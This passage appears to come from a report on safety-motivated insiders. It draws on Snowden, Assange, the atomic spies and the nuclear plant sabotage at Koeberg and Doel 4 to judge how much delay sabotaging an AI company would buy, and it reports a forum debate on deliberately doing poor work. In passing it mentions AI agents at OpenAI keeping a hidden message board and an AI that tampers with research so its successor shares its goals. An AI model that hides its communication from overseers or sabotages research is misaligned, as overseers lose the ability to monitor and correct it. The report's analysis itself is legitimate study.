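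Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed President Trump's attempt to tie its renewal to a voting bill, and McDaniel (2026) described senators' worries about Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. It would therefore be wrong to credit Snowden with the lapse. The surveillance has also continued, because existing court orders stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. That could be as late as 17 March 2027, by a calculation reported in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In mid-November Congress had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill.

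The NSA also collects communications overseas under a 1981 presidential order, which the USA FREEDOM Act did not change, though Obama extended some privacy protections to foreigners in January 2014. A case that began with Snowden's revelations twice led European courts to strike down data-transfer agreements. A further presidential order in 2022 then gave people in qualifying countries a way to complain about American surveillance.

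In September 2020, long after the phone-records programme had ended, a federal appeals court held that the bulk collection had been illegal and said that it might also have been unconstitutional. The case, United States v. Moalin, was an appeal by a San Diego taxi driver and three other men against their convictions for sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. The men learned of the programme's role in their case only because officials, defending it after the leak, had cited the case as a success. The judges upheld the convictions because they found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They also found that officials had exaggerated the programme's importance to the case.

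The reforms went furthest where the government had the least intelligence to lose. An official privacy board reported in January 2014 that it could find no terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference. By contrast, the government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence, relies on information from Section 702. Congress has restricted how agencies search that information, but it repeatedly renewed the programme before the lapse, including for two years in 2024 and briefly in 2026.

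The gains in scrutiny have lasted longer. ODNI began publishing yearly surveillance statistics in June 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act made many of them compulsory. Those figures show that surveillance under Section 702 has grown. The act also required the government to release significant opinions of the secret court and allowed the court to hear from independent lawyers.

Snowden probably could not have achieved this lawfully. A protected disclosure would have gone to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, which already knew about the phone records programme. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, had hinted for years that the government's interpretation of the law would shock the public, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. This argument supports disclosing the phone records programme, but it is a much weaker justification for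 releasing material about spying on foreign governments, which most people already assumed the NSA did.

### Assange's case for making an organisation more secretive

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, argued in 2006 that tighter secrecy is a benefit of leaking, though this report has so far treated it as a drawback. His *Conspiracy as governance* treats an authoritarian government as a network of people who must exchange information to plan and act. Overland's *‘Open-eyed conspiracy his time doth take’* points out that this theory locates a government's power in its control of information, whereas others locate it in its monopoly on violence.

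In this argument, a group's total power can be calculated by adding up the amount of important information that passes between each pair of members. Ten people who all confide in one another have 45 links. If a leak frightens them so much that each will confide in only three others, 15 links remain, and the group has lost two-thirds of its power even though it still has all ten members. Assange concluded that a conspiracy "that cannot think is powerless to preserve itself". He expected leaks to damage unjust organisations more than open ones, because unjust organisations depend more on secrecy and have more to fear from exposure. On this view, a leader who responds to a leak by restricting information is doing what the leaker wants.

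The first step of the argument fits the evidence. After Manning's leak, the State Department cut off access to its cables for readers across the military. But officials also understood the danger of sharing too little and tried to limit it. Executive Order 13587 begins by stating that national security requires agencies to share classified information "immediately with authorized users around the world", and it put one committee in charge of both sharing and protecting information. No public study shows how much less analysts shared after 2011, or whether their work suffered.

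The evidence for the second step, that the organisation becomes less capable, is weaker. The NSA could hardly have monitored nearly four times as many Section 702 targets if it was losing its ability to function, although that figure measures the scale of the surveillance and not the quality of the analysis. The NSA probably did lose some capability as commercial encryption spread. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that Snowden's revelations had brought that spread forward by about seven years. If he was right, technology companies and their customers hindered the NSA more than fear among its staff did.

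The best support for Assange's view that poor internal communication can cripple an intelligence service comes from before the September 11 attacks, when the CIA and the FBI failed to share what they knew about two of the future hijackers. The official commission on the attacks treated this as a serious failure. In that case, however, poor communication prevented officials from protecting the public. The push to share more widely after the attacks was one reason Manning, an analyst in Iraq, could read so many diplomatic cables.

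Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, made a similar point about Assange's theory. It doubted that leaks would have the effect he wanted and argued that good governments need discretion too. The objection applies even more strongly to leaks by safety-motivated insiders at AI companies, because people who look for dangers rely on the same internal communication as people who build the product. People checking for danger need to know what several teams are doing, while a small team can keep training a model in isolation. At OpenAI in 2026, risky tests resumed partly because news of the agents' hidden message board had not reached the leaders in charge.

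Assange could reply that secrecy also slows AI development, since researchers learn from colleagues on other projects. That would help a safety-motivated insider only if the slowdown outweighed the loss of safety work and competitors did not take the lead. Meta's experience after the Facebook Files is not encouraging, since its former researchers say the company restricted studies of harm while it continued to develop its virtual reality products.

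## Atomic spies and the treatment of nuclear scientists

Unlike Manning and Snowden, who gave their documents to the public, the physicists Alan Nunn May, Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs secretly passed information to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. At least two of them said they did it to make the world safer. All three worked on the joint American, British and Canadian effort to build an atomic bomb, the American part of which was called the Manhattan Project. Many of their colleagues also thought it dangerous for one country to hold the bomb alone, and from the autumn of 1945 they campaigned openly for international control. The discovery of the spies hurt that campaign and later exposed the whole profession to suspicion.

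### Three physicists and their reasons

Nunn May, a British physicist at the project's laboratory in Montreal, gave a Soviet officer samples of two forms of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction in 1945. He also confessed to writing a report on everything he knew about atomic energy, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In his confession of early 1946, he called the affair painful and said he had seen it as "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". He took some money and whisky from his contact but denied acting for gain. A British court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he served a little over six.

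Hall was 19 and working at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, when he approached the Soviets in October 1944. He gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had feared what the United States might do with a nuclear monopoly if a depression followed the war. He admitted he had been "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" and had misjudged the Soviet state. But he suggested that an unbroken monopoly might have led to an atomic attack on China around 1950, and said that if he had helped to prevent one, he accepted the charge of changing history.

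Fuchs, a German refugee, came to the United States with a British scientific mission and passed on far more than Nunn May did. His confession of January 1950 is mainly about loyalty. He described his "complete confidence in Russian policy" and his belief that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. He later came to doubt Soviet policy but kept supplying information until 1949. Of the three, he least fits the description of a safety-motivated insider.

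A man facing prison has good reason to describe his motives as noble, and Hall had half a century to think about his. Fuchs and Nunn May were Communists, and Hall sympathised with the Soviet Union, so for all three, making the world safer also meant strengthening a government they admired. Hall's case closely fits the unilateralist's curse because he acted on his own estimate of the Soviet government and later admitted that he had misjudged it.

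Scientists had poor lawful alternatives to leaking during the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, as a first step towards international control. Both refused, and Churchill wondered whether to have Bohr confined. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos late that year after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and security officers suspected him of spying. After Hiroshima revealed the project's existence, scientists could argue about the bomb in public.

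### The scientists' lobby and the Canadian spy case

The Army backed the first bill on the postwar control of atomic energy, named May-Johnson after its sponsors. Scientists argued that it gave the military too much power over the technology, and President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says their new movement pressed this argument particularly hard. They had unusual prestige as the men who had made the bomb, and by the end of 1945 President Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge. *Liminal 1946*, a month-by-month account by the historian Wellerstein (2013), describes McMahon's bill as close to what the scientists would have written themselves, with no special secrecy provisions.

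General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, disliked the new bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, his objections included its weak security provisions, the small role it gave the military, and civilian custody of the weapons.

The spy case became public while the Senate was holding hearings. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed a spy ring. The governments involved had kept the case quiet for five months. Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the story to the press in February 1946. Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from what he considered most important, but the news was useful against opponents of secrecy. Historians have proposed other sources for the first broadcast about the case. If Wellerstein is right, an official who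 wanted more secrecy helped start the backlash by leaking the story.

Canadian authorities arrested 21 people, and courts convicted 11. According to the Joint Committee, Nunn May was the only member of the ring who had passed atomic secrets, though many people came to associate the ring with them. The committee took his spying more seriously than Groves had, because Nunn May had visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building plutonium reactors.

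In April the Senate committee rewrote McMahon's bill, replacing a section called "Dissemination of Information" with one called "Control of Information" and giving the military an official liaison committee. In June the House began adding a maximum penalty of death and FBI investigations of everyone with access to the secrets. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, and both additions remained in the law that Truman signed on 1 August.

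The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the category "restricted data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, without any action by the new Atomic Energy Commission, though the Commission could release it. This was unusually complete securitization, since Congress reversed the normal presumption that people may share what they discover, and did so for an entire field of science.

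Wellerstein says the Gouzenko affair caused McMahon and his colleagues to "change their tune a bit", which is direct but modest support for a causal link. The timing fits, since the secrecy clause came two months after the news. But relations with the Soviet Union were also getting worse for other reasons. The same month the spy story broke, the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, warning that the Soviet Union saw itself in permanent conflict with the West. Wellerstein also thinks the scientists' movement had lost its momentum by the spring, and that its members mostly wanted a bill that kept the military from running everything.

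Some secrecy would certainly have come without the spies. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that physicists began voluntarily withholding fission research before the Manhattan Project existed. The project was then among the most secretive of the war. Even the May-Johnson bill would have let officials decide what to classify under ordinary military rules. In Wellerstein's view, the new law's secrecy provisions were much worse than those in the bill the scientists had defeated. The spy case probably helps explain that difference. The scientists did keep civilian control, which they had fought for hardest.

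### The end of sharing with Britain and Canada

The act also barred the United States from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Together with the rules on restricted data, this ended most of the wartime partnership with Britain and Canada. One possible reason for the break is that Nunn May, a British scientist, had betrayed the joint project from a Canadian laboratory.

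Most of Congress did not know when it voted that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share the work, because the agreement was still secret. McMahon later said he would have written the law differently if he had known about it. Truman was also reluctant to help Britain build its own plants, and told the British prime minister so in April 1946. The spy case made it harder to argue for sharing with allies, but there is little sign that it created the wish to keep the monopoly.

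The effect of Fuchs's arrest is clearer. The three countries had restored a limited exchange of technical information through an arrangement known as the modus vivendi. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, treats the arrangement as part of a wider reshaping of the alliance. By late 1949 the countries were negotiating a much fuller exchange. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950. Within days McMahon told reporters that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, had testified that the project did not notify him of Fuchs or the British mission at the time, according to Papers Past's *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy without checking it. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the arrest froze the talks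 for the rest of his time in office. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation did not return until 1958.

### How suspicion spread to theoretical physicists

In a June 1947 article, J. Parnell Thomas, the new chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which investigated alleged Communists, wrote that scientists had "a weakness for attending meetings, signing petitions" and joining Communist fronts (quoted in Peery and Emrich, *AAI Protesting the Politicization of Science*, 2013). This political activity was lawful, and much of it was the kind that had defeated the May-Johnson bill.

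The physicist Edward Condon was an early target. He had advised McMahon's committee on the 1946 bill and ran the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In March 1948 HUAC called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Officials cleared him repeatedly and nobody showed that he had passed on a secret, but he left government in 1951 and later lost another post over his clearance. Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* describes how investigators looked for signs of subversion in the politics of scientists who supported arms control, labour unions or civil rights. These scientists could lose their clearances, be dismissed from universities or be blacklisted.

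Truman's loyalty programme, which began in 1947, applied to every federal employee. By a common estimate, about 2,700 people had lost their jobs under it and its successor by 1956, and some 12,000 had resigned. No comparable total exists for scientists, and no count could include those who avoided signing a petition or researching a subject to stay out of trouble.

In *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, the historian of physics David Kaiser (2007) asked why theoretical physicists attracted more scrutiny than other scientists. He counted more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all connected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theorist who had directed Los Alamos. Kaiser argued that this connection could explain who was targeted, but not why people found the charge believable.

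His explanation begins with the Smyth Report, the Army's official account of the bomb, published in August 1945. The report could include only information that would not help anyone build a bomb. This excluded most of the engineering, metallurgy and chemistry but allowed a great deal of theoretical physics, so readers got the impression that theorists had built the bomb. In fact, the Manhattan Project had employed more than 125,000 people at over 30 sites, and the theorists at Los Alamos could never calculate the design from first principles.

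Kaiser then traced ten answers that Americans gave between 1945 and 1955 to the question of what the atomic secret was. At first many people said there was none, or that the only secret had been whether a bomb would work. Until 1948 those who believed in a secret usually meant raw materials, factories and manufacturing skill, which nobody could carry away on a slip of paper. In September 1948, during an election campaign, HUAC announced that an unnamed "Scientist X" had given a Communist agent a "complicated formula" in 1943. The New York Times ran at least eight front-page headlines on the story within about a year. After that, popular accounts of the secret concentrated on formulas, blueprints and theories, which implied that the people to fear were those who wrote formulas.

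Fuchs was a theorist, and his case seemed to confirm suspicions about theorists. Kaiser quotes an April 1951 Joint Committee document that attributed to theorists "an almost diseased yearning to remold the world" in the image of their science. Newspapers dwelt on theorists' thin frames and stooping shoulders. In December 1956 Alexander Holtzoff, the judge in all five cases against theorists from Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, said he had inferred that the younger generation of physicists had "succumbed to Communistic propaganda".

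The suspicion had some basis. According to the Nuclear Museum, many of Oppenheimer's best students at Berkeley had joined the Communist Party, moved by the Depression and by Soviet opposition to the Nazis. Party members had supplied atomic secrets. But a few spies were poor grounds for suspecting a whole profession. The Joint Committee named four people with direct access as betrayers of atomic secrets. Only Fuchs was a theoretical physicist, and one of the others, David Greenglass, was a machinist. Joseph Weinberg, whom HUAC called "Scientist X", was never charged with espionage, and a jury acquitted him of perjury in 1953. David Bohm, another Berkeley theorist, was acquitted of contempt after refusing to answer HUAC's questions, but he still lost his position at Princeton.

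Hall was not on the committee's list. FBI agents had questioned him in March 1951, but the evidence against him came from decoded Soviet cables that the government wanted to keep secret, and prosecutors never charged him. He had been one of the most important spies at Los Alamos, yet he went on to a quiet career in biology while investigators pursued theorists for their politics.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

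Oppenheimer was the best-known casualty. In November 1953 William Borden wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had been executive director of the Joint Committee when its staff compiled the 1951 study of Fuchs and the other spies. President Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one. No good evidence has emerged that he spied for anyone. The energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

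The spy cases were only one of the reasons for Oppenheimer's hearing. The FBI had opened a file on him in March 1941 because of his left-wing contacts, before Fuchs had joined any atomic project, according to Famous Trials' *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*. He had also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and had made a personal enemy of Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman. The Fuchs case made a far-fetched accusation against Oppenheimer easier to believe, because people now knew that a trusted theorist at Los Alamos could be a Soviet agent.

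One of the charges shows how far the inquiry had moved from espionage, because it treated the defense of a colleague as evidence about security. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) recounts that the board thought Oppenheimer open to "coercion", partly because Condon had pressed him to take back testimony he had given HUAC against a third physicist, Bernard Peters.

### Whether ending the monopoly made the world safer

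Hall, however, argued that a second nuclear power restrained the first. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the spies, so they can take credit only for its getting one sooner.

The Joint Committee estimated that espionage saved the Soviets at least 18 months. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, thought they could have built one without it by 1951 or 1952. Kaiser was more cautious. Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, admitted in the 1990s that espionage had helped with the first bomb, but most of the claims about how much it helped came from former KGB officers, who had reason to exaggerate. Kaiser also noted that every later nuclear power took longer than the United States had, because countries cannot get factories or practical skill from documents. If the spies saved the Soviets little time,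 both the harm they did and any good they did were small.

By the committee's figure, the American monopoly would have lasted until at least early 1951 instead of ending in August 1949, when the Soviets tested their first bomb. The extra months would have included the most dangerous ones of the Korean War. On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops driving the Americans back, Truman told reporters that use of the bomb had always been under consideration. Hall's claim depends largely on why Truman did not use it.

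The Soviet bomb was probably a minor reason the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons. The Soviets then had a handful of weapons and the Americans about 300. Truman's advisers worried about alarmed allies, a shortage of good targets and a general war in which the Soviet army could overrun western Europe with or without nuclear weapons. The United States had also shown restraint during the Berlin blockade of 1948, when it had no nuclear rival.

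An earlier Soviet bomb may also have made war more likely. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South but changed his mind early in 1950, and historians count the successful Soviet test among his reasons, along with the Communist victory in China. The Korean War killed more than two million people. The test also pushed Truman towards developing the hydrogen bomb, which he ordered on 31 January 1950. On balance, the evidence for Hall's view is weak for the months by which the spies sped up the Soviet bomb, although nobody can rule out that Soviet weapons made some difference in a crisis that came close to nuclear use.

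### Spying for a state and informing the public

A leak to a newspaper would not justify the reaction that these men provoked. They strengthened a hostile dictatorship, and because they acted in secret, the public learned nothing from them about the dangers of the bomb. The 1946 act set penalties according to motive, reserving death or life imprisonment for people who intended to injure the United States and setting a maximum of ten years for those who only had reason to believe that a disclosure would injure it or help another country. The investigations of physicists also drew on a fear of communism that long predated the bomb. People who worry about AI have no comparable tie to a foreign government, although officials may still treat publishing a technical secret as helping a rival state.

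There was also a leak to the public in 1946. In March, a committee under David Lilienthal, with technical advice from Oppenheimer, sent the State Department a secret plan to place the world's uranium under an international authority. Someone leaked it, and the department then published it officially. Truman and his secretary of state had little enthusiasm for the plan, but Wellerstein writes that publication led people to see it as the American position. The plan contained policy but no instructions for making a bomb, and no spy scare followed. Negotiations at the United Nations had nearly collapsed by September, mainly because Stalin would not accept inspection and the Americans would not give up their weapons first.

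## Insider sabotage at nuclear plants and how much delay it bought

Unlike the atomic spies, who helped one government get a dangerous technology sooner, a safety-motivated saboteur would want to delay it for everyone, so the case for sabotage depends largely on how long a delay it can cause. No such sabotage has been confirmed at a leading AI company, but insiders have damaged nuclear power plants, which are also expensive and closely guarded. Two of those attacks happened long enough ago that we know what the owners did next. One was political and the motive for the other is unknown, so they are better evidence about delay than about how people would treat a saboteur who acted out of concern for safety.

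### Koeberg

In December 1982, bombs damaged Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town that was close to starting up. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at the plant, carried out the attack on his last working day there, acting for the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting apartheid. Nobody died, and no radiation escaped because the reactors did not yet contain fuel. The ANC wanted to embarrass a government that already called it a terrorist organisation. It objected mainly to that government rather than to nuclear power.

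Estimates usually say the attack delayed the plant by 18 months and cost 500 million rand, a little under $500 million at the time. The 18-month figure looks too high, at least for the first of the two reactors. That reactor began supplying electricity on 4 April 1984, less than 16 months after the attack, so an 18-month delay would mean it would otherwise have started before the attack happened. The real delay was probably closer to a year. The second reactor followed in July 1985.

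Escom, the state electricity company, repaired the damage and finished the plant, which still operates. The plant's first reactor is licensed until 2044, so even an 18-month delay would be a small part of its life. The attack did not slow South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, which used uranium enriched at another site and produced six bombs by the end of the 1980s.

Little is public about what Escom changed at Koeberg after the sabotage. The main law on guarding such sites, the National Key Points Act, was already in force. Parliament had passed it in 1980, after ANC attacks on plants that made oil from coal, and it made the owners of important sites responsible for securing them. South Africa was tightening security against the ANC anyway, so it would be hard to attribute much of the tighter security to the sabotage at Koeberg.

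The attack succeeded by the ANC's standards, whether or not the plant stayed closed, because it showed that the movement could reach one of the best-protected sites in the country. An insider who thought the reactors were dangerous would have had to consider the same attack a failure once the reactors started running.

### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 somebody deliberately damaged the steam turbine of Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. The reactor shut down automatically. The damage was outside the nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation was released. Investigators suspected an insider, but nobody has publicly identified the culprit, and the motive is unknown. Reporters later discovered that a man who had worked at Doel for a contractor had left in 2012 to fight in Syria, but no one has shown that he was connected to the sabotage.

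Doel 4 returned to service on 19 December, after 136 days. Published estimates of the cost range from about $100 million to $200 million. Two other Belgian reactors had been closed since March because of flaws in their pressure vessels. With Doel 4 also shut, Belgium was without about half of its nuclear capacity, and the government prepared for planned power cuts that winter. It never needed them, partly because Belgium could import electricity from its neighbours.

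If the saboteur opposed nuclear power, the long-term result was disappointing. In 2015 Belgium extended the lives of two older reactors at Doel by ten years, citing the security of its electricity supply. The sabotage may have contributed a little to that decision, though the shutdown of the two flawed reactors had removed twice as much capacity. Doel 4 was due to close in 2025, but Belgium has since extended its life to 2035.

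The security changes are clearer than at Koeberg. Electrabel, the plant's operator, installed more cameras, restricted access and required two people to be present in some sensitive areas. These measures directly addressed what had gone wrong, so the sabotage very probably caused them. Soldiers also began guarding Belgium's nuclear sites in 2016, but the terrorist attacks in Paris the previous November are a much better explanation for that than the sabotage.

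Both owners restarted because the damage did not change their reasons for wanting the plant. They had already spent most of the money, and their customers still needed electricity. A project with weak finances or political support might not have recovered, so two cases cannot prove that sabotage never ends a project. But the leading AI companies have plenty of money and strong commercial reasons to repair any damage.

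### What six weeks at Anthropic would buy

An AI company also has competitors, which can develop a dangerous capability while it makes repairs, just as Belgium could replace some of Doel 4's electricity with imports. Delaying one company therefore may not achieve a safety-motivated insider's aim of delaying the danger.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the difference for a delay that did not involve sabotage. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining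 to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to alignment projects.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In its mathematical model, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. The main inputs are the computing power available, how much of the research work AI can do, and how well it judges which experiments to run. ronbodkin, who built a variant of the model, explains in *AI Takeoff* (2026) that it assumes computing power will grow by about 180% a year, whatever happens to AI progress. The forecasters can add a policy or a delay and see how much later the model reaches milestones such as an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

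Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days across many possible futures, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Each day of postponed training therefore delays dangerous capabilities by about 5% to 7% of a day.

The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models while the training run is postponed. When the run starts in January, they can apply what they have learned since November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

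At the same ratio, even longer interruptions would gain a saboteur little time. A shutdown as long as Doel 4's would postpone dangerous capabilities by about 6 to 10 days, and the 18 months claimed for Koeberg would postpone them by about 26 to 39 days. A one-month postponement would require holding up a company's training for between 14 and 21 months. These figures are only illustrations, because a longer interruption might have a disproportionately larger effect. Sabotage could also halt the research itself, which Anthropic's delay did not do, and each lost day would then postpone dangerous capabilities by more.

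The model's assumptions are uncertain too. When ronbodkin assumed that AI would improve slowly at the kinds of research judgment that are hardest to measure, his version reached the white-collar milestone in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is much larger than the effect of any delay discussed here. But the AI Futures Project compares two futures with the same assumptions, so its estimate of a delay's effect may be better than its estimate of the date.

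*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its position in six weeks while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system barely changes. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have paused anyway.

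A different kind of delay is much more effective in the same model. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, more than two and a half times its length.

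The waiting period is more effective than the one-time postponement of a training run because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Sabotage also usually causes a single delay, after which the owner repairs the damage and makes a second attempt harder, as Electrabel did. A rule that slows every model works only if companies or governments adopt and enforce it, and sabotage that makes them less willing to cooperate could lose more time than it gained.

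How people use the time also matters. Anthropic's delay freed staff to work on alignment, but after an act of sabotage many of the same people would be repairing systems and answering investigators' questions. OpenAI had an unplanned interruption in July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed to use the time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

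### If one company dropped out

Sabotage that put a company out of business would be a much larger interruption. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, a writer who follows AI risk closely, discussed a company leaving the race voluntarily. He estimated that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. At a 10% slowdown, ten months of work would take about eleven.

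Alexander thought even that was optimistic, because it assumed that the company could keep its researchers and computers from going to other companies. He thought the researchers would more likely find jobs elsewhere and the cloud providers would find other customers. The leading project would then have more talent and computing power, and progress might speed up. If the company that left was the most careful one, it would lose its influence over the others and become a warning about "the danger of ever listening to doomers".

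His estimate is a personal judgment about a company that withdraws, not one that an insider has damaged. A damaged company would probably keep most of its staff, so there is less reason to expect a speed-up. It would also recover. If one company stopped completely and this slowed the whole field by 10% for six weeks, the field would lose about four days of progress. This is close to the AI Futures Project's figure, although the two estimates use different reasoning and the agreement may be partly luck.

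Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Alexander, who has no such interest, reached much the same one.

### A short delay at the decisive moment

These averages treat every day of delay as about equally valuable, but some days would probably matter far more. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their successors so quickly that a few weeks could bring changes that once took years. The AI Futures Project itself argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that time gained late in this process is worth the most, because mistakes are more dangerous by then and the AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Three days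 might be enough to finish a test that would otherwise come too late.

Delaying the leading company could also slow its competitors if they depend heavily on its ideas. *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and may steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy. If the leader is reckless and the runner-up is careful, a delay of a few weeks might decide which of them builds the most powerful system first.

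But the leader's advantage would also give it time to be careful. Alexander describes a plan in which a leading company gets one to six months ahead and then spends that time on alignment research before going further. Sabotage would use up the lead before the company could do this research. A six-week setback would take almost half of a three-month lead, and the company might then rush to win back its position. An insider would therefore need to predict how every serious competitor would behave, which is very hard to do from inside one company.

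They would also need to recognise the decisive moment. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that pausing too early may add nothing to the time available later, or even reduce it. Alexander recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to save a pause until AI could help with alignment research, when even six months would provide a lot of breathing room. He thinks that time has come, but says the same reasoning always favours waiting another year. Informed people who agree about the danger could easily choose different dates.

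Even a well-timed delay helps only if safety staff can use it. After discovering sabotage, a company would probably suspend access to its newest models while it looked for the culprit, and employees known to fear those models would be obvious suspects. Outside evaluators could lose access as well. If the sabotage postponed the danger by three days but kept safety staff away from the models for a week, they would have less time to study the models than without the sabotage. Losing that time would do the most harm just when extra time would be most useful.

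Sabotage by a person could also hide sabotage by an AI. One of the dangers the AI Futures Project wants to postpone is a system that interferes with research so that its successor shares its goals. Staff would look for signs of this in failed experiments and unexplained code changes, which would be much harder to interpret if an employee had secretly caused some of them.

This reply is an inference, because no AI company has publicly gone through such an episode. It is weaker at a company whose managers already ignore the safety team, since there is less useful safety work to interrupt. Assange would add that suspicion also slows the rest of the company. But a company in a close race would have strong reason to restore access first for the people building the model.

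### The argument for deliberately poor work

Some people have proposed a quieter form of sabotage. In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to military work on terms that Anthropic had refused, some people said that OpenAI's employees had a duty to resign. An engineer disagreed in a post on an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, writing that the employees were only "obligated to stop doing good work". The engineer thought they had little to fear from being caught, because anyone with OpenAI on their résumé could easily get another job.

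Deliberately poor work is sabotage if it degrades what the employer is making. Doing only what a contract requires is different, and several commenters thought this could be acceptable at a company doing serious harm. They objected to pretending to work properly while secretly letting things go wrong. One wrote that an employee lets colleagues believe every day that they are all on the same team, and that anyone who objects to the company's direction can leave.

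The engineer answered that OpenAI's leaders had broken their commitments first, by abandoning the company's original charitable purpose, and deserved the same treatment. One commenter conceded that the point was legitimate. Another replied that in a long series of dealings, each side tends to feel that the other keeps betraying it. That commenter had once considered taking a job at OpenAI in order to do it badly, and had found it hard to decide whether that would be ethical. Turning against an employer after joining in good faith seemed much worse to the commenter, because everyone else who relied on that person would have to wonder whether they would be betrayed next.

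Other objections were about whether the plan would work. One commenter predicted that if some employees stopped doing good work and others carried on, OpenAI's systems would become less safe without arriving any later. This is persuasive, because much of the work of keeping a system safe is noticing problems and reporting them. If employees stopped caring, more warnings would fail to reach the people in charge, as one did before the attack on Hugging Face.

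Commenters also disagreed about who would benefit from a weaker OpenAI. One expected it to help Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI, and doubted that either would be safer. Another thought the three leading companies were so far ahead that weakening any of them would help, just as banning two of the three fastest runners from a race would almost certainly make the winning time slower. This comparison leaves out Alexander's point that researchers who leave OpenAI can take their skills to a competitor.

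There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI followed the advice. The engineer admitted writing the post quickly and offered to take it down and write a better one. Such public calls can still harm people who ignore them. Every researcher makes mistakes, and a manager who has read such a post may start to suspect that a worried employee's mistakes are deliberate, which the employee would find almost impossible to disprove.

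## Environmental sabotage and public opinion about radical acts

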